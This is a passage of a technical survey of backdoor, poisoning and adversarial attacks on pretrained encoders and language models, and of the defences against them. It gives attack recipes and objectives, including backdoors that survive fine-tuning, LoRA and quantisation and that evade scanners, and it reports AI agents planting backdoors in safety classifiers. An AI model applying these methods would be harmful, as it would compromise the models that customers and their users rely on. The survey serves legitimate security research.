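| CLIP, zero-shot | Traffic signs | 29.83% | 29.84% | 1.96% | 99.82% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Everyday objects | 94.60% | 92.80% | 10.08% | 99.96% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | House numbers | 11.73% | 11.16% | 53.55% | 100.00% |

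The zero-shot result for house numbers means little in practice, because a classifier with 12% accuracy on ten digits is useless even without an attack. The other rows are strong evidence that the attack works on large encoders when the customer freezes them, but none of these tests involved retraining the encoder.

The attack also depends on the student classifying the reference picture correctly, which the attacker can't check in advance. In a test with three pictures of trucks, one gave a success rate of 99.73%, but the student misclassified the other two, which gave 11.64% and 0.23%. Using all three gave 99.24%, so an attacker can largely avoid this problem by collecting several pictures.

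Unlike a latent backdoor, BadEncoder doesn't require labelled pictures of the student's other classes, and one altered encoder can attack several tasks. With a separate trigger for each of three tasks, it succeeded at least 93.35% of the time on each. Jia and colleagues also adapted the latent attack to encoders and found that it succeeded at most 24.16% of the time, compared with at least 98.73% for BadEncoder. The comparison favours BadEncoder because the latent attack had only one picture of the target, which had also weakened it in Yao and colleagues' own tests.

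### Poisoning pairs of images and captions

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked the training data instead of the weights. They argued that somebody is likely to poison data that developers collect from the web and never review. Their attacker can add image-caption pairs to the training data but controls nothing else.

To make a model misclassify one chosen picture as a basketball, the attacker publishes copies of it with various captions that mention basketballs. Training brings the features of a picture and its caption closer together, and it can do this by changing either. The attacker wants it to change the picture's features, which is easier when the captions vary. For a backdoor, the attacker instead puts the same small patch on many different pictures and gives them captions that mention the target class.

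Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP-style models on three million captioned images from the web. Three poisoned pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, made a zero-shot classifier with 1,000 possible labels give a chosen image the attacker's label 40% of the time. A backdoor triggered by a patch covering less than 1% of the image needed 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, for a 50% success rate.

It is less clear how well this backdoor carries over to student models. When the researchers trained a linear classifier on the poisoned encoder's features, the backdoor sometimes failed even though it worked in the zero-shot classifier, and they didn't explain why. But the attack on a single picture worked on the linear classifier whenever it worked on the zero-shot one.

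The number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share of the data. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or three million, measured by how similar the features of triggered pictures were. With 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened once the dataset reached two million pairs. These results don't necessarily hold for CLIP's 400 million pairs, of which 0.01% would be 40,000. Larger models were also easier to backdoor, at least up to 30 million weights, the largest size tested.

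Developers could try to remove the poisoned pairs before training, but many existing filters rely on class labels, which data like CLIP's doesn't have (*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, 2025).

### Surviving full fine-tuning

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) introduces a backdoor for image encoders that customers retrain completely on data the attacker has never seen. The attacker still has to guess the kind of task and the target class, and needs a small labelled dataset for that kind of task.

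The attacker starts by training several imitation students on this dataset, then searches for a faint trigger pattern δ that minimises

−log(1 − p₀(a | x + δ)) + 2 · averageₖ[−log pₖ(a | x + δ)].

Here p₀(a | x + δ) is the probability that the original model gives class a, the attacker's target, for a picture x with the trigger pattern δ added, and pₖ is the same probability for the k-th imitation student. The pattern should therefore have no effect on the original model but make the students choose class a. Next, the attacker trains the model on the customer's likely task and the backdoor together, while keeping its weights and outputs close to those of the original. Before release, the attacker trains the model once more to suppress its response to the trigger.

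The main comparison used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The student model sorted aerial photographs into 45 types of scene, and the target class was "parking lot". FAB and Hibernated are two other attacks that plant a backdoor meant to start working after fine-tuning.

| Attack | Success after the attacker's poisoning | Success after the customer's full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 99.51% | 87.05% |
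| FAB | 97.25% | 22.40% |
| Hibernated | 6.96% | 12.30% |
| Latent backdoor | 1.27% | 2.26% |

The latent backdoor's 2.26% is about what an attack with no effect would score if the 45 classes were equally common. The suppression step reduced the trigger's success to 0.01% before fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence that the attacker hid the backdoor well, because the model was then only 2.09% accurate on aerial photographs and couldn't recognise parking lots at all.

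Jin and colleagues also report a stricter "flip rate", which counts only pictures from other classes that the trigger moved into the target class. The flip rate and the success rate differ greatly when there are few classes. In a two-class test on tissue slides, the latent backdoor had a success rate of 57.02% but a flip rate of 1.89%, because many slides already had the target's label. Jin and colleagues' attack had a flip rate of 71.81% in that test, not far above the 63.26% for Hibernated.

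When the attacker and the customer used different collections of aerial photographs, the flip rate was 87.46% for ResNet-50, 48.91% for CLIP and 39.74% for DINOv2, another public encoder. The flip rate fell to almost zero when the pictures differed more. A backdoor prepared with photographs of house numbers had a flip rate of 45.22% when the customer trained on similar photographs, but only 0.04% when the customer trained on handwritten digits. Both tasks had the same digits and labels, so an attack can fail even if the attacker anticipates the right classes. The backdoor can also disappear if the customer's training data includes most of the pictures the attacker poisoned, with their correct labels.

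### Low-rank adapters

Many customers now avoid retraining a large model's own weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the pretrained weight matrix W stays frozen, and the customer trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, to get

W′ = W + s · BA,

where s is a fixed scale. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank of 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Any backdoor in W remains there, and the adapter has to overpower it.

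In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) poisoned three language models using datasets related to the customer's, then trained each on clean text. The table shows how often the word "mn" still produced the attacker's label. RoRA is their modified version of LoRA.

| Model | Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Film reviews | 77.63% | 99.70% | 7.48% |
| BERT | Product reviews | 43.17% | 92.58% | 2.70% |
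| BERT | Grammar | 99.62% | 100% | 4.85% |
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | 13.75% | 99.74% | 6.49% |
| RoBERTa | Product reviews | 46.08% | 99.93% | 7.28% |
| RoBERTa | Grammar | 99.86% | 100% | 5.69% |
| LLaMA | Film reviews | 33.66% | 100% | 2.31% |
| LLaMA | Product reviews | 99.58% | 100% | 4.37% |
| LLaMA | Grammar | 100% | 100% | 30.24% |

LoRA left the backdoor almost intact in every case. Full fine-tuning usually weakened it on reviews, but by very different amounts. The grammar results are hard to interpret because adding "mn" makes a sentence ungrammatical, and the attacker's label, 0, means "ungrammatical" in that dataset. A classifier with no backdoor could therefore give the same answer.

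Researchers often blame LoRA's low rank, but Luong and Chen argue that its updates are mainly too weak. For a linear classifier, they prove that the correct label beats the attacker's on triggered text whenever

s > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ).

σ_pre and σ_Δ measure the most that the pretrained weights and the adapter can stretch an input. ρ_bd describes how strongly the trigger favours the attacker's label, and ρ_eff how strongly the adapter favours the correct one, after allowing for the trigger's effect on it. If the two ρ values are equal, σ_pre is 20 and σ_Δ is 0.5, any scale above 40 is enough. The proof doesn't show that a smaller scale must fail. In their experiments, making an ordinary adapter much stronger did eventually remove the backdoor, but very large scales also damaged accuracy on clean text.

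RoRA randomly switches off some of the pretrained weights during training, so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself. It also discourages the adapter from reusing the pretrained weights' main directions, and scales up the adapter after training. This didn't always stop the attack. When the trigger was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", the attack still succeeded 60.06% of the time against BERT and 74.90% against RoBERTa on the grammar task.

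There is much less evidence on adapters for images. In a single test, Jin and colleagues used LoRA to train a ResNet-18 to read house numbers, changing 2.54% of the weights, and their backdoor succeeded 54.98% of the time.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, often 8 instead of 32, so that the model runs faster and uses less memory. The rounding changes every weight slightly, which might disrupt a backdoor.

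Quantising a model usually doesn't remove a backdoor. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), backdoors succeeded more than 90% of the time in every configuration, and converting weights to 8 bits left success rates unchanged at above 99%. Of the five defences tested, only Neural Cleanse detected the backdoors at full precision, and it failed on the 8-bit models. A customer should therefore scan a model before quantising it, not only afterwards.

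An attacker can use quantisation to activate a backdoor. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment of this kind on small image classifiers. An ordinary backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time at full precision. At 8 bits, that backdoor and one designed to work only after quantisation each succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The results were more mixed for models that check whether content is safe. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents planted backdoors by editing the weights of two such models, ShieldGemma 2 and QwenGuard. The backdoor in one edited version of ShieldGemma kept a 100% success rate after quantisation to either 8 or 4 bits. Quantisation removed the backdoors from the other edited models but also ruined the models. At 4 bits, for example, another version of ShieldGemma classified every input as safe. The unedited models still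 worked after quantisation, so these failures might alert a customer to the tampering.

### Scanning published encoders

Ideally, a customer would detect a backdoor before building anything on the encoder. Neural Cleanse can't examine an encoder directly, because an encoder has no classes to check. Jia and colleagues ran it on three students built from their backdoored encoders. The students' anomaly scores ranged from 1.25 to 1.94, below the threshold of 2 for reporting a backdoor.

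They also adapted MNTD, a method that trains a classifier to recognise backdoored networks from their outputs. Its average accuracy on three clean and three backdoored encoders was 52%, about the same as guessing. This estimate is rough because the test used only six encoders.

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) introduced DECREE, a scanner that searches for a trigger without using classes and reports a backdoor if the trigger it finds is unusually small. It was more than 95% accurate in most of the original tests. Accuracy reflects both missed backdoors and false alarms, and false alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. If one published encoder in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scanner that caught 95% of backdoors but flagged 5% of clean encoders would raise about 50 false alarms for every backdoor it found.

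DECREE did much worse against the 2026 attack. Jin and colleagues tested DECREE and Neural Cleanse on ten clean models, five altered models before fine-tuning, and five altered models after fine-tuning.

| Scanner | Clean models flagged | Altered models flagged before fine-tuning | Altered models flagged after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DECREE | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

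Even the single detection was partly luck, since the attacker's class wasn't among the five that Neural Cleanse found most suspicious. There were no false alarms on the ten clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level.

DeDe, which checks individual pictures instead of the model, rejected 79% to 89% of clean pictures. CLIP-Inspector, a scanner that works only on CLIP models, did better. It flagged all five backdoored models, and the repair that followed cut the attack's success rate to 2.15% while keeping accuracy at 95.07%. The scanner can't help a customer who starts from ResNet-50, the encoder on which the attack was most effective.

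Text models allow a simpler check, because a defender can try every word. Kurita and colleagues added each word in the vocabulary to sample texts and measured how often it changed the label. In the film-review and toxicity models, the triggers stood out as rare words with an unusually strong effect. They were harder to spot in the spam model, where the attack was weaker. The researchers expected the check to work less well on more complicated triggers, such as combinations of words.

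## Defences and how they fared, 2018–2026

A feature-imitation attack works only if the student receives almost exactly the picture the attacker made and the student's layers behave almost exactly like the teacher's. In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed one defence to break each condition, and also suggested combining several students. Later defences mostly change the student so that attackers can no longer predict its behaviour from the teacher's. Many stopped most attacks in tests, but the attackers in those tests usually didn't know about the defence.

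### Dropping random pixels

The simplest defence removes a random share of a picture's pixels before the student classifies it. Wang and colleagues did this three times for each picture and took the majority answer, or a random answer if all three differed. The student doesn't change, so an owner can add this defence to a model already in use.

Dropping about 40% of the pixels cut the success rate of targeted attacks on the face-recognition student model from 92.6% to 30.3%, but also lowered the model's accuracy from 98.55% to 91.4%. Untargeted attacks still succeeded 92.47% of the time. Dropout can spoil the altered picture's resemblance to a chosen person, but it doesn't restore the features of the person pictured, so it does little against someone who only wants to avoid recognition. It was no use for the iris-recognition student model, which is sensitive to noise. That model's accuracy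 collapsed when only 2% of the pixels were dropped, and targeted attacks still succeeded 55.5% of the time.

An attacker who expects dropout can include it in the search. The attacker would then solve

minimise the average over m of D(T_K(m ∘ x′), T_K(x_t)), subject to d(x′, x_s) < P,

where each m is a random mask with the value 0 at the dropped pixels and 1 elsewhere. The altered picture now has to imitate the target whichever pixels the student drops. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that attackers could get around the defence by adding dropout to their search, but they didn't measure how well this works.

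### Moving the student's features away from the teacher's

The other defence they tested retrains the student so that its features differ from the teacher's. The owner starts with a student that has frozen layers, unfreezes all of them, and trains on the same pictures again to solve

minimise the classification loss, subject to Σₓ ‖ |W_s| ∘ (T_K(x) − S_K(x)) ‖ > D_th.

T_K(x) and S_K(x) are the teacher's and student's features for a training picture x at layer K, and D_th is the smallest total difference the owner will accept. |W_s| multiplies the difference in each feature by how strongly the next layer relies on that feature. For example, if a feature feeds into the next layer with weights of 0.5 and −1.5, their absolute values add to 2, so a difference of 3 in that feature counts as 6. The owner can raise D_th step by step as long as the student remains accurate enough.

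| Student | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Targeted success before | Targeted success after | Untargeted success before | Untargeted success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 98.55% | 95.69% | 92.6% | 30.87% | 100% | 91.45% |
| Irises | 88.27% | 91.0% | 100% | 12.6% | 100% | 94.83% |

This retraining offers a better trade-off than dropout, and it made the iris student more accurate. It also stopped the 2018 fingerprinting method from identifying the teacher. Even with the correct teacher's fingerprint images, the Gini coefficient averaged more than 0.98 for both students, far above the cut-off of 0.1. However, retraining the face student took two hours instead of several minutes.

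A large difference in features doesn't guarantee protection. Suppose the retrained student adds 10 to each of the teacher's features and adjusts the next layer's biases to cancel this out. The student would easily meet the constraint, but it would give every picture the same scores as before, and any picture that matched the target's features in the teacher would still match them in the student. The lower attack success rates suggest that training produced a more useful change, but the owner has to test for this and can't rely on the value of D_th.

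### The claim that no countermeasure exists

Wang and colleagues wrote that this scheme "has no clear countermeasures", because attackers lack the student's training data and so can't reproduce the retrained student. They didn't test this claim with an attacker who knew about the scheme, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

An attacker who accepts any wrong answer doesn't need to counter the defence, since the existing attack still succeeds more than 90% of the time. An attacker who wants a particular answer can retry with another source image. If each attempt independently had a 30.87% chance of success, three attempts would give a 67% chance of at least one succeeding. The real chance may be lower, because some targets could be harder to imitate than others.

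An attacker doesn't need an exact copy of the student. Someone who wants to fool a system that recognises public figures could collect other photographs of them, retrain several substitute students in the same way, and look for alterations that work on all of them. Zhu and colleagues used several substitute networks for their convex polytope attack. Retraining is random, so the substitutes might differ too much from the real student for this to work, which would need to be tested. Ordinary black-box attacks also remain possible, because they rely on queries to the student and don't use the teacher.

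### Combining students and adding checkers

An owner could also build several students from different teachers and let them vote. If an attacker makes a picture for one teacher, it may fool that teacher's student and lose the vote to the others. Wang and colleagues suggested this but didn't test it, and they described the likely response. The attacker can add up the feature distances for all the teachers and minimise

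Σⱼ D(Tⱼ(x′), Tⱼ(x_t)), subject to d(x′, x_s) < P,

where Tⱼ(x) stands for teacher j's features. Matching several networks within the same budget is harder than matching one, but other researchers had already fooled ensembles of networks this way when they had full access to them. Most public image teachers also learned from ImageNet. The deepfake experiments of 2026 suggest that such shared pretraining helps altered pictures fool more than one network.

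Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, kept the ordinary student and added classifiers that check its answer, each distinguishing only two classes. To build a checker, the defender prunes the parts of the teacher that pictures of its two classes activate least, trains the last layers on those classes, and then alternates between pruning and retraining to recover accuracy. Each pair of classes activates different parts of the teacher, so the checkers differ from the teacher and from one another.

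Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of Alice so that the student labels it as Bob. The system randomly chooses five checkers, each trained to tell Bob from one other person, such as Carol or David, and rejects the picture unless all five choose Bob. A genuine photograph of Bob should pass, but the pruned checkers are less likely to recognise the altered one as Bob. Because all five must agree, even checkers answering at random would let through only 1 in 32 altered pictures. Part of the protection may therefore come from checkers that don't recognise the face.

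Wu and colleagues used images of 83 people's faces and 43 types of traffic sign to compare their method with the two defences that Wang and colleagues had tested.

| Defence | Accuracy, faces | Targeted success, faces | Untargeted success, faces | Accuracy, signs | Targeted success, signs | Untargeted success, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 92.5% | 99.8% | 96.5% | 43.5% | 95.2% |
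| Random dropout | 49.0% | 4.8% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.9% |
| Feature-distance retraining | 95.1% | 20.6% | 79.0% | 94.0% | 8.4% | 62.7% |
| Five checkers | 91.6% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 92.9% | 5.6% | 8.1% |

The figures for feature-distance retraining broadly match the original ones. The dropout result looks unfair because it comes from a setting that halves the face student's accuracy, which nobody would choose when a milder one had kept it at 91.4%. The checkers are the only defence in the table that stopped most untargeted attacks, but with them the system rejected or misclassified about one genuine face in 12.

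They also slowed each decision from 0.54 to 2.11 seconds on one processor core. Wu and colleagues report only 3% more memory, but that figure seems to include just one 14.25-megabyte set of pruning marks, which record the weights a checker leaves out. The 83 people form 3,403 possible pairs, so storing a separate set for each pair would take about 48 gigabytes.

### What happened when the attacker knew

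Wu and colleagues then gave the attacker more information, following advice from Nicholas Carlini and others not to assume a defence will stay secret.

| Attacker's knowledge | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the checkers | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| Knows the method but not how much the defender pruned each layer | 10.1% | 40.0% |
| Can build identical pruned models | 26.2% | 80.1% |

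They concluded that the defence "still maintains the robustness of the system". That is hard to accept for untargeted attacks, which the defence was supposed to stop, because the best-informed attacker succeeded 80.1% of the time. Even when the attacker did not know the pruning ratios, the success rate rose almost fivefold.

The attacks in the last two rows appear to have faced a single checker instead of five, which complicates the comparison. If five checkers made independent mistakes, a picture with an 80.1% chance of passing each one would pass all five about 33% of the time. The checkers come from the same teacher, so their mistakes probably aren't independent. The true figure may therefore lie between 33% and 80%, and even the low end of that range is much higher than 8.5%.

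### Starting again from random weights

The students in those tests had frozen layers. In *Renofeation*, Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) tested whether full fine-tuning was safer, using Rezaei and Liu's 2019 single-feature attack. They adapted the attack to alter an existing picture and set a generous limit on the change to each pixel, 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 102 out of 255. They counted any wrong label as a success, but only for pictures the student had originally classified correctly.

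Fine-tuned students were often vulnerable. With a ResNet-18 teacher trained on ImageNet, the attack fooled the fully fine-tuned student on 89.36% of dog pictures but 14.07% of flower pictures. Across the five tasks tested, students whose weights and features had moved further from the teacher's tended to be harder to fool.

Renofeation therefore throws away the teacher's weights and keeps only its features as a guide. The student starts from random weights θ and learns to minimise

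L(θ) + λ · Σ_l ‖f_l(x, θ) − f_l(x, θ₀)‖²,

where L is the classification loss, f_l(x, θ) is the student's features at layer l, and θ₀ is the teacher's weights. The second term teaches the student to produce similar features for the training pictures. To stop it from copying the teacher too exactly, Chin and colleagues randomly drop 10% of the features during training and average the student's weights over many points late in training.

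Renofeation need not contradict feature-distance retraining, which pushes the two networks' features apart, because it makes the networks similar only on the customer's few training pictures. They can still behave differently on other pictures, and the attacker's altered pictures are unlike anything in the training set.

The averages below are for ResNet-18 students on five tasks: dogs, birds, human actions, indoor scenes and flowers. DELTA is a form of fine-tuning that uses the same feature-matching term but starts from the teacher's weights. Adversarial training adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data.

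| Method | Average accuracy | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Training only the final layer | 77.2% | 92.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.6% | 56.5% |
| DELTA | 83.0% | 74.3% |
| DELTA with adversarial training | 81.7% | 54.7% |
| DELTA from random weights | 81.7% | 31.8% |
| Renofeation | 81.7% | 6.9% |
| Training from random weights without a teacher | 67.9% | 5.5% |

Starting from random weights protected networks better than adversarial training did, with almost the same accuracy. Adding dropout and weight averaging removed most of the remaining risk. Renofeation, which combines all three techniques, was nearly as hard to fool as a network trained without the pretrained teacher, and almost 14 percentage points more accurate.

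Renofeation's accuracy loss was unusually large on dogs, where it scored 6.3 points below DELTA, probably because the dog pictures are a subset of ImageNet and the teacher's weights already contain most of what the student needs. Its average disadvantage also grows when data is scarce. With a third of the training pictures, its average accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 75.4% for DELTA, though the attack still succeeded only 9.3% of the time. Renofeation also took 90,000 training steps, compared with 30,000 for fine-tuning.

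Chin and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, always aimed at the same feature, and didn't test an attacker who knew about Renofeation. Such an attacker could build a similar student from other pictures and make adversarial inputs for it instead of for the teacher. The low success rates are good evidence that random weights block attacks made on the unmodified teacher, but much weaker evidence about attacks made on an imitation of the student.

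### Keeping only the weights the task needs

Starting the student from random weights discards everything the teacher's weights contain. *ReMoS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tried to reset only the weights the student doesn't need. The idea comes from software engineering, where a developer can lower the risk of inheriting bugs by copying only the relevant part of a library.

Their method has four steps.

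1. The customer runs the training pictures through the teacher and records how often each neuron becomes active, and from this how often the task uses each weight.
2. The customer combines this frequency with the size of the weight to get a score.
3. The customer keeps the weights that the scores mark as relevant and resets the others.
4. The customer fine-tunes the whole student.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often malicious inputs that worked on a teacher also worked on its students. With ordinary fine-tuning, the rates for images were 58.01% and 52.58% for two kinds of adversarial input and 72.91% for a latent backdoor. For text models, the rates ranged from 64.86% to 97.85%. Their defence, ReMoS, cut the image rates by 63% to 78% for adversarial inputs and by 86% for the backdoor, with less than 2% loss of accuracy. These are relative reductions, so they would leave adversarial success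 at roughly 12% to 21% and backdoor success at about 10%.

Text models benefited less. A 40% reduction in adversarial success would still leave the two text attacks with success rates of about 39% and 57%, which is a serious problem. Accuracy fell by less than 3%.

The developers of SeaM, a competing method, retested ReMoS in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023). In one comparison on ResNet-18, the inheritance rate was 44% with standard fine-tuning, 20% with ReMoS and 12% with SeaM, which removes more weights. ReMoS roughly halved the rate, a smaller improvement than its developers had reported for images. It reset only 10% of the weights in ResNet-18 and 3% in ResNet-50. Most of the weights it resets are in the later layers, which may explain why resetting so few makes a difference.

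Under the ReMoS threat model, the attacker has the teacher and knows the type of task, but does not have the student or its data. An attacker with similar pictures could repeat the first three steps, estimate which weights the customer kept, and target features that depend on them. This should work better the more closely the attacker's pictures resemble the customer's.

### Robustness that comes with the teacher

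Customers would have less to do if they could start from a teacher that small changes don't easily mislead. The margin calculation used earlier for feature imitation shows how a student could inherit this property. Suppose no change within the attacker's budget can move the teacher's features for a picture by more than a distance ρ. In a deep-layer feature extractor, the correct class a then stays ahead of a rival r whenever

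m > ‖w_a − w_r‖ · ρ,

where m is now the margin for the unaltered picture, and w_a and w_r are the student's final weights for the two classes, as before. The student's owner doesn't have to do any adversarial training, because the frozen layers already limit the attacker.

The argument that a robust teacher protects its student may fail when the student has new classes, because these may be sensitive to feature changes that don't affect the teacher's own labels. It also fails if the customer retrains the layers that produce the features.

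Ali Shafahi and others proposed this kind of transfer in 2020. As Chin and colleagues describe it, the teacher learns robust features through adversarial training, and the student inherits them. The aim is to protect the student even against attackers who can see its weights, which is harder than Renofeation's goal of stopping only attacks crafted on the teacher.

### The 2026 defence for pretrained encoders

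*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, February 2026) provides more recent evidence on inherited robustness. Its method, ZePAD, is meant to protect student models for many tasks after adversarial training on just one dataset. ZePAD uses three encoders, each with its own classifier.

Two are public encoders that different self-supervised methods produced. The defender trains both on altered pictures, so that they give the correct labels and keep the distances between pictures' features close to those for clean pictures. The defender trains the third encoder locally on clean pictures only, to preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs. If mᵢ is the highest probability that classifier i gives to any class, its confidence score and its share of the final vote are

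cᵢ = mᵢ · exp(3(mᵢ − 0.5)) and Wᵢ = cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ.

If the two adversarially trained encoders each give a class 90% probability and the clean encoder gives its top class 50%, their confidence scores are about 2.99 each and 0.5 respectively, so the clean encoder gets only 8% of the vote. The method relies on the clean encoder being less confident about altered pictures than the other two.

Lei and colleagues tested this on encoders from 11 self-supervised methods, mainly against AdvEncoder, a 2023 attack that makes one pattern to apply to many pictures. The averages below are for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, and each pattern could change a pixel value by up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. "Clean" and "altered" are the student's accuracy on clean and altered pictures.

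| Student's task | Clean, no defence | Clean, trained on CIFAR-10 | Clean, trained on the task's data | Altered, no defence | Altered, trained on CIFAR-10 | Altered, trained on the task's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (STL-10) | 82.63% | 84.86% | 82.51% | 52.03% | 73.19% | 73.13% |
| Animals | 88.52% | 92.13% | 98.14% | 54.22% | 73.94% | 88.46% |
| Traffic signs | 79.18% | 83.30% | 94.51% | 17.22% | 55.00% | 74.93% |
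| House numbers | 66.41% | 77.12% | 94.59% | 13.11% | 59.47% | 86.97% |

Robustness seems to carry over to other tasks, but it weakens as they become less similar to the original task. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 protected student models for STL-10, which has nearly the same classes, as well as adversarial training on STL-10 did. It was much less effective for traffic signs and house numbers than adversarial training on images from those tasks.

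Adversarial training accounts for only part of the improvement. In a separate test on animal pictures, accuracy on altered pictures was 35.46% with one encoder and no defence, 59.40% with three encoders that had no adversarial training, and 74.71% with the full method. More than half of the gain came from adding encoders that the attacker hadn't targeted.

ZePAD can train its encoders on house numbers, while the undefended student uses a frozen encoder that learned from CIFAR-10, so ZePAD's large improvements in clean accuracy are less surprising. A fully fine-tuned student would be a fairer comparison. ZePAD also doesn't always achieve "zero sacrifice". For an encoder trained with the SupCon method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.22% to 92.39%.

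ZePAD also did better than Gen-AF, the defence proposed in 2024 in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*. On STL-10, with a SimCLR encoder pretrained on ImageNet, ZePAD was 73.26% accurate on images altered by AdvEncoder and 82.07% accurate on clean images, compared with 62.28% and 68.69% for Gen-AF. Lei and colleagues say that Gen-AF lowers clean accuracy from 81.99%, but their main results list 66.14% for an undefended student with the same encoder and task, which is lower than Gen-AF's 68.69%.

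The tests covered four more attacks: PAP, SSP and two older universal ones. With the same SimCLR encoder, ZePAD's accuracy on the altered pictures was between 72.10% and 77.56%. All five attacks were untargeted. The tests predate the targeted attack on encoders that appeared in May 2026.

In the test labelled "white-box", the attacker had both public encoders but not the clean one or the complete system. ZePAD still averaged 86.80% accuracy on altered animal pictures and 89.10% on altered house numbers. It did worst on ImageNet20, a subset of ImageNet, where it averaged 52.35% and scored only 30.75% with one pair of encoders. Knowing the encoders can therefore help the attacker considerably, at least on some tasks.

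An attacker who knew the voting rule might try to make the clean encoder confidently wrong. Lei and colleagues argue mathematically that its confidence should be lower on altered pictures, but they assume that each classifier's confidence approximates the true probability of a label. Attackers look for pictures where this assumption fails. For example, Rezaei and Liu crafted pictures that student models for face recognition matched to a person with more than 99% confidence. The attacker would have to train a substitute for the clean encoder, since the defender keeps the real one private, and Lei and colleagues did not test this.

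### Comparing what the defences require

The table compares the accuracy and computing costs with the strongest test of an attacker who adapts to the defence.

| Defence | What the defender must control | Main cost | Attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dropout | Incoming pictures | About 7 points of face accuracy | Not tested, but the countermeasure is known |
| Feature-distance retraining | All the student's weights and its training data | Two hours of training and about 3 points of face accuracy | Not tested |
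| Students from several teachers | Training of every student | One more student to train and run per teacher | Not tested, nor was the defence itself |
| Five pruned checkers | Student's training data and the right to reject pictures | Four times the running time and 6.5 points of face accuracy | Tested: untargeted success rose from 8.5% to as much as 80.1% |
| Renofeation | The student's entire training | Three times as many training steps and about 1 point of accuracy compared with DELTA | Not tested |
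| ReMoS | The student's starting weights and training | Up to about 3% of accuracy | Threat model excludes access to the student and its data |
| ZePAD | Training of three encoders and their classifiers | About 30% more running time and 2.3 times the memory | Partly tested: the attacker had two of the three encoders |

Only dropout works without access to the student's training. A customer whose vendor hides the weights and training method could apply dropout to inputs before sending them to the service, but couldn't use feature-distance retraining, Renofeation or ReMoS unless the vendor offered them.

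## How far services in use today meet the attacks' conditions

Attacks on student models work best when the attacker knows the teacher and the customer has barely changed it. Customers who download a public model and train it themselves can easily create those conditions. When a hosted service builds the classifier, the provider chooses the starting model and the training method, and often doesn't disclose either.

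### How current services build a classifier

Google still trains image classifiers automatically from a customer's labelled pictures. According to Google Cloud's *Train and use your own models*, this AutoML service is now part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Google Cloud's list of retired features gives 31 July 2024 as the shutdown date for the original AutoML Vision, which researchers tested with poisoned pictures in 2020.

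According to Google Cloud's *AutoMlImageClassification*, a customer can start from a base model only if it is in the customer's own project. Otherwise, Google trains the new model "from scratch", which could mean that it starts from random weights or only that it doesn't build on the customer's earlier models. Google Cloud's *准备要分类的图片训练数据*, a guide to preparing training pictures, recommends about 1,000 pictures per label but sets the minimum at ten. Networks trained from random weights usually do badly with so few, so Google may well use a pretrained network of its own. The default training budget is a day on eight nodes, which doesn't show which layers change during training.

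An attacker might instead get hold of the finished student. According to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API*, customers can't export the default image model, but they can export the mobile versions to phones and other devices. Someone who extracts such a model from an app has all its weights and doesn't need the teacher.

Microsoft is closing Custom Vision, its comparable service, and will support existing customers until 25 September 2028. Microsoft's *What is Custom Vision?* suggests starting with 50 pictures per label, but doesn't name a base model or the layers the service trains. Microsoft Q&A's *Model missing in Computer vision* gives a minimum of five pictures for classification. A service that accepts so few pictures almost certainly starts from a pretrained network, and probably changes little of it. Customers can export these models too. Microsoft recommends replacing Custom Vision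 with its AutoML service or with generative models that customers direct with written prompts. A customer who only writes prompts doesn't train a student, so an attacker would have to fool the generative model itself.

Amazon's Rekognition Custom Labels also trains classifiers on customers' pictures. Amazon closed two other Rekognition features to new customers on 30 April 2026 but left the rest, including Custom Labels, available, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*. The notice doesn't describe how Custom Labels trains its models.

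On a model hub such as Hugging Face, customers pick a named model, download its weights and decide which layers or adapters to train. They can also do this on Google's computers, because Google runs training code that customers write. A student hosted by Google may therefore have a public teacher.

| Service | Base model | Layers trained | Returns confidence scores | Finished model can be exported | Status |
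|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AutoML, images | The customer's own earlier model, or "from scratch" | Unknown | Unknown | Mobile versions only | Available |
| Microsoft Custom Vision | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Support ends in September 2028 |
| Amazon Rekognition Custom Labels | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not among the features closed in April 2026 |
| Model hubs such as Hugging Face | Named and downloadable | Customer decides | Customer decides | Customer already has it | Available |

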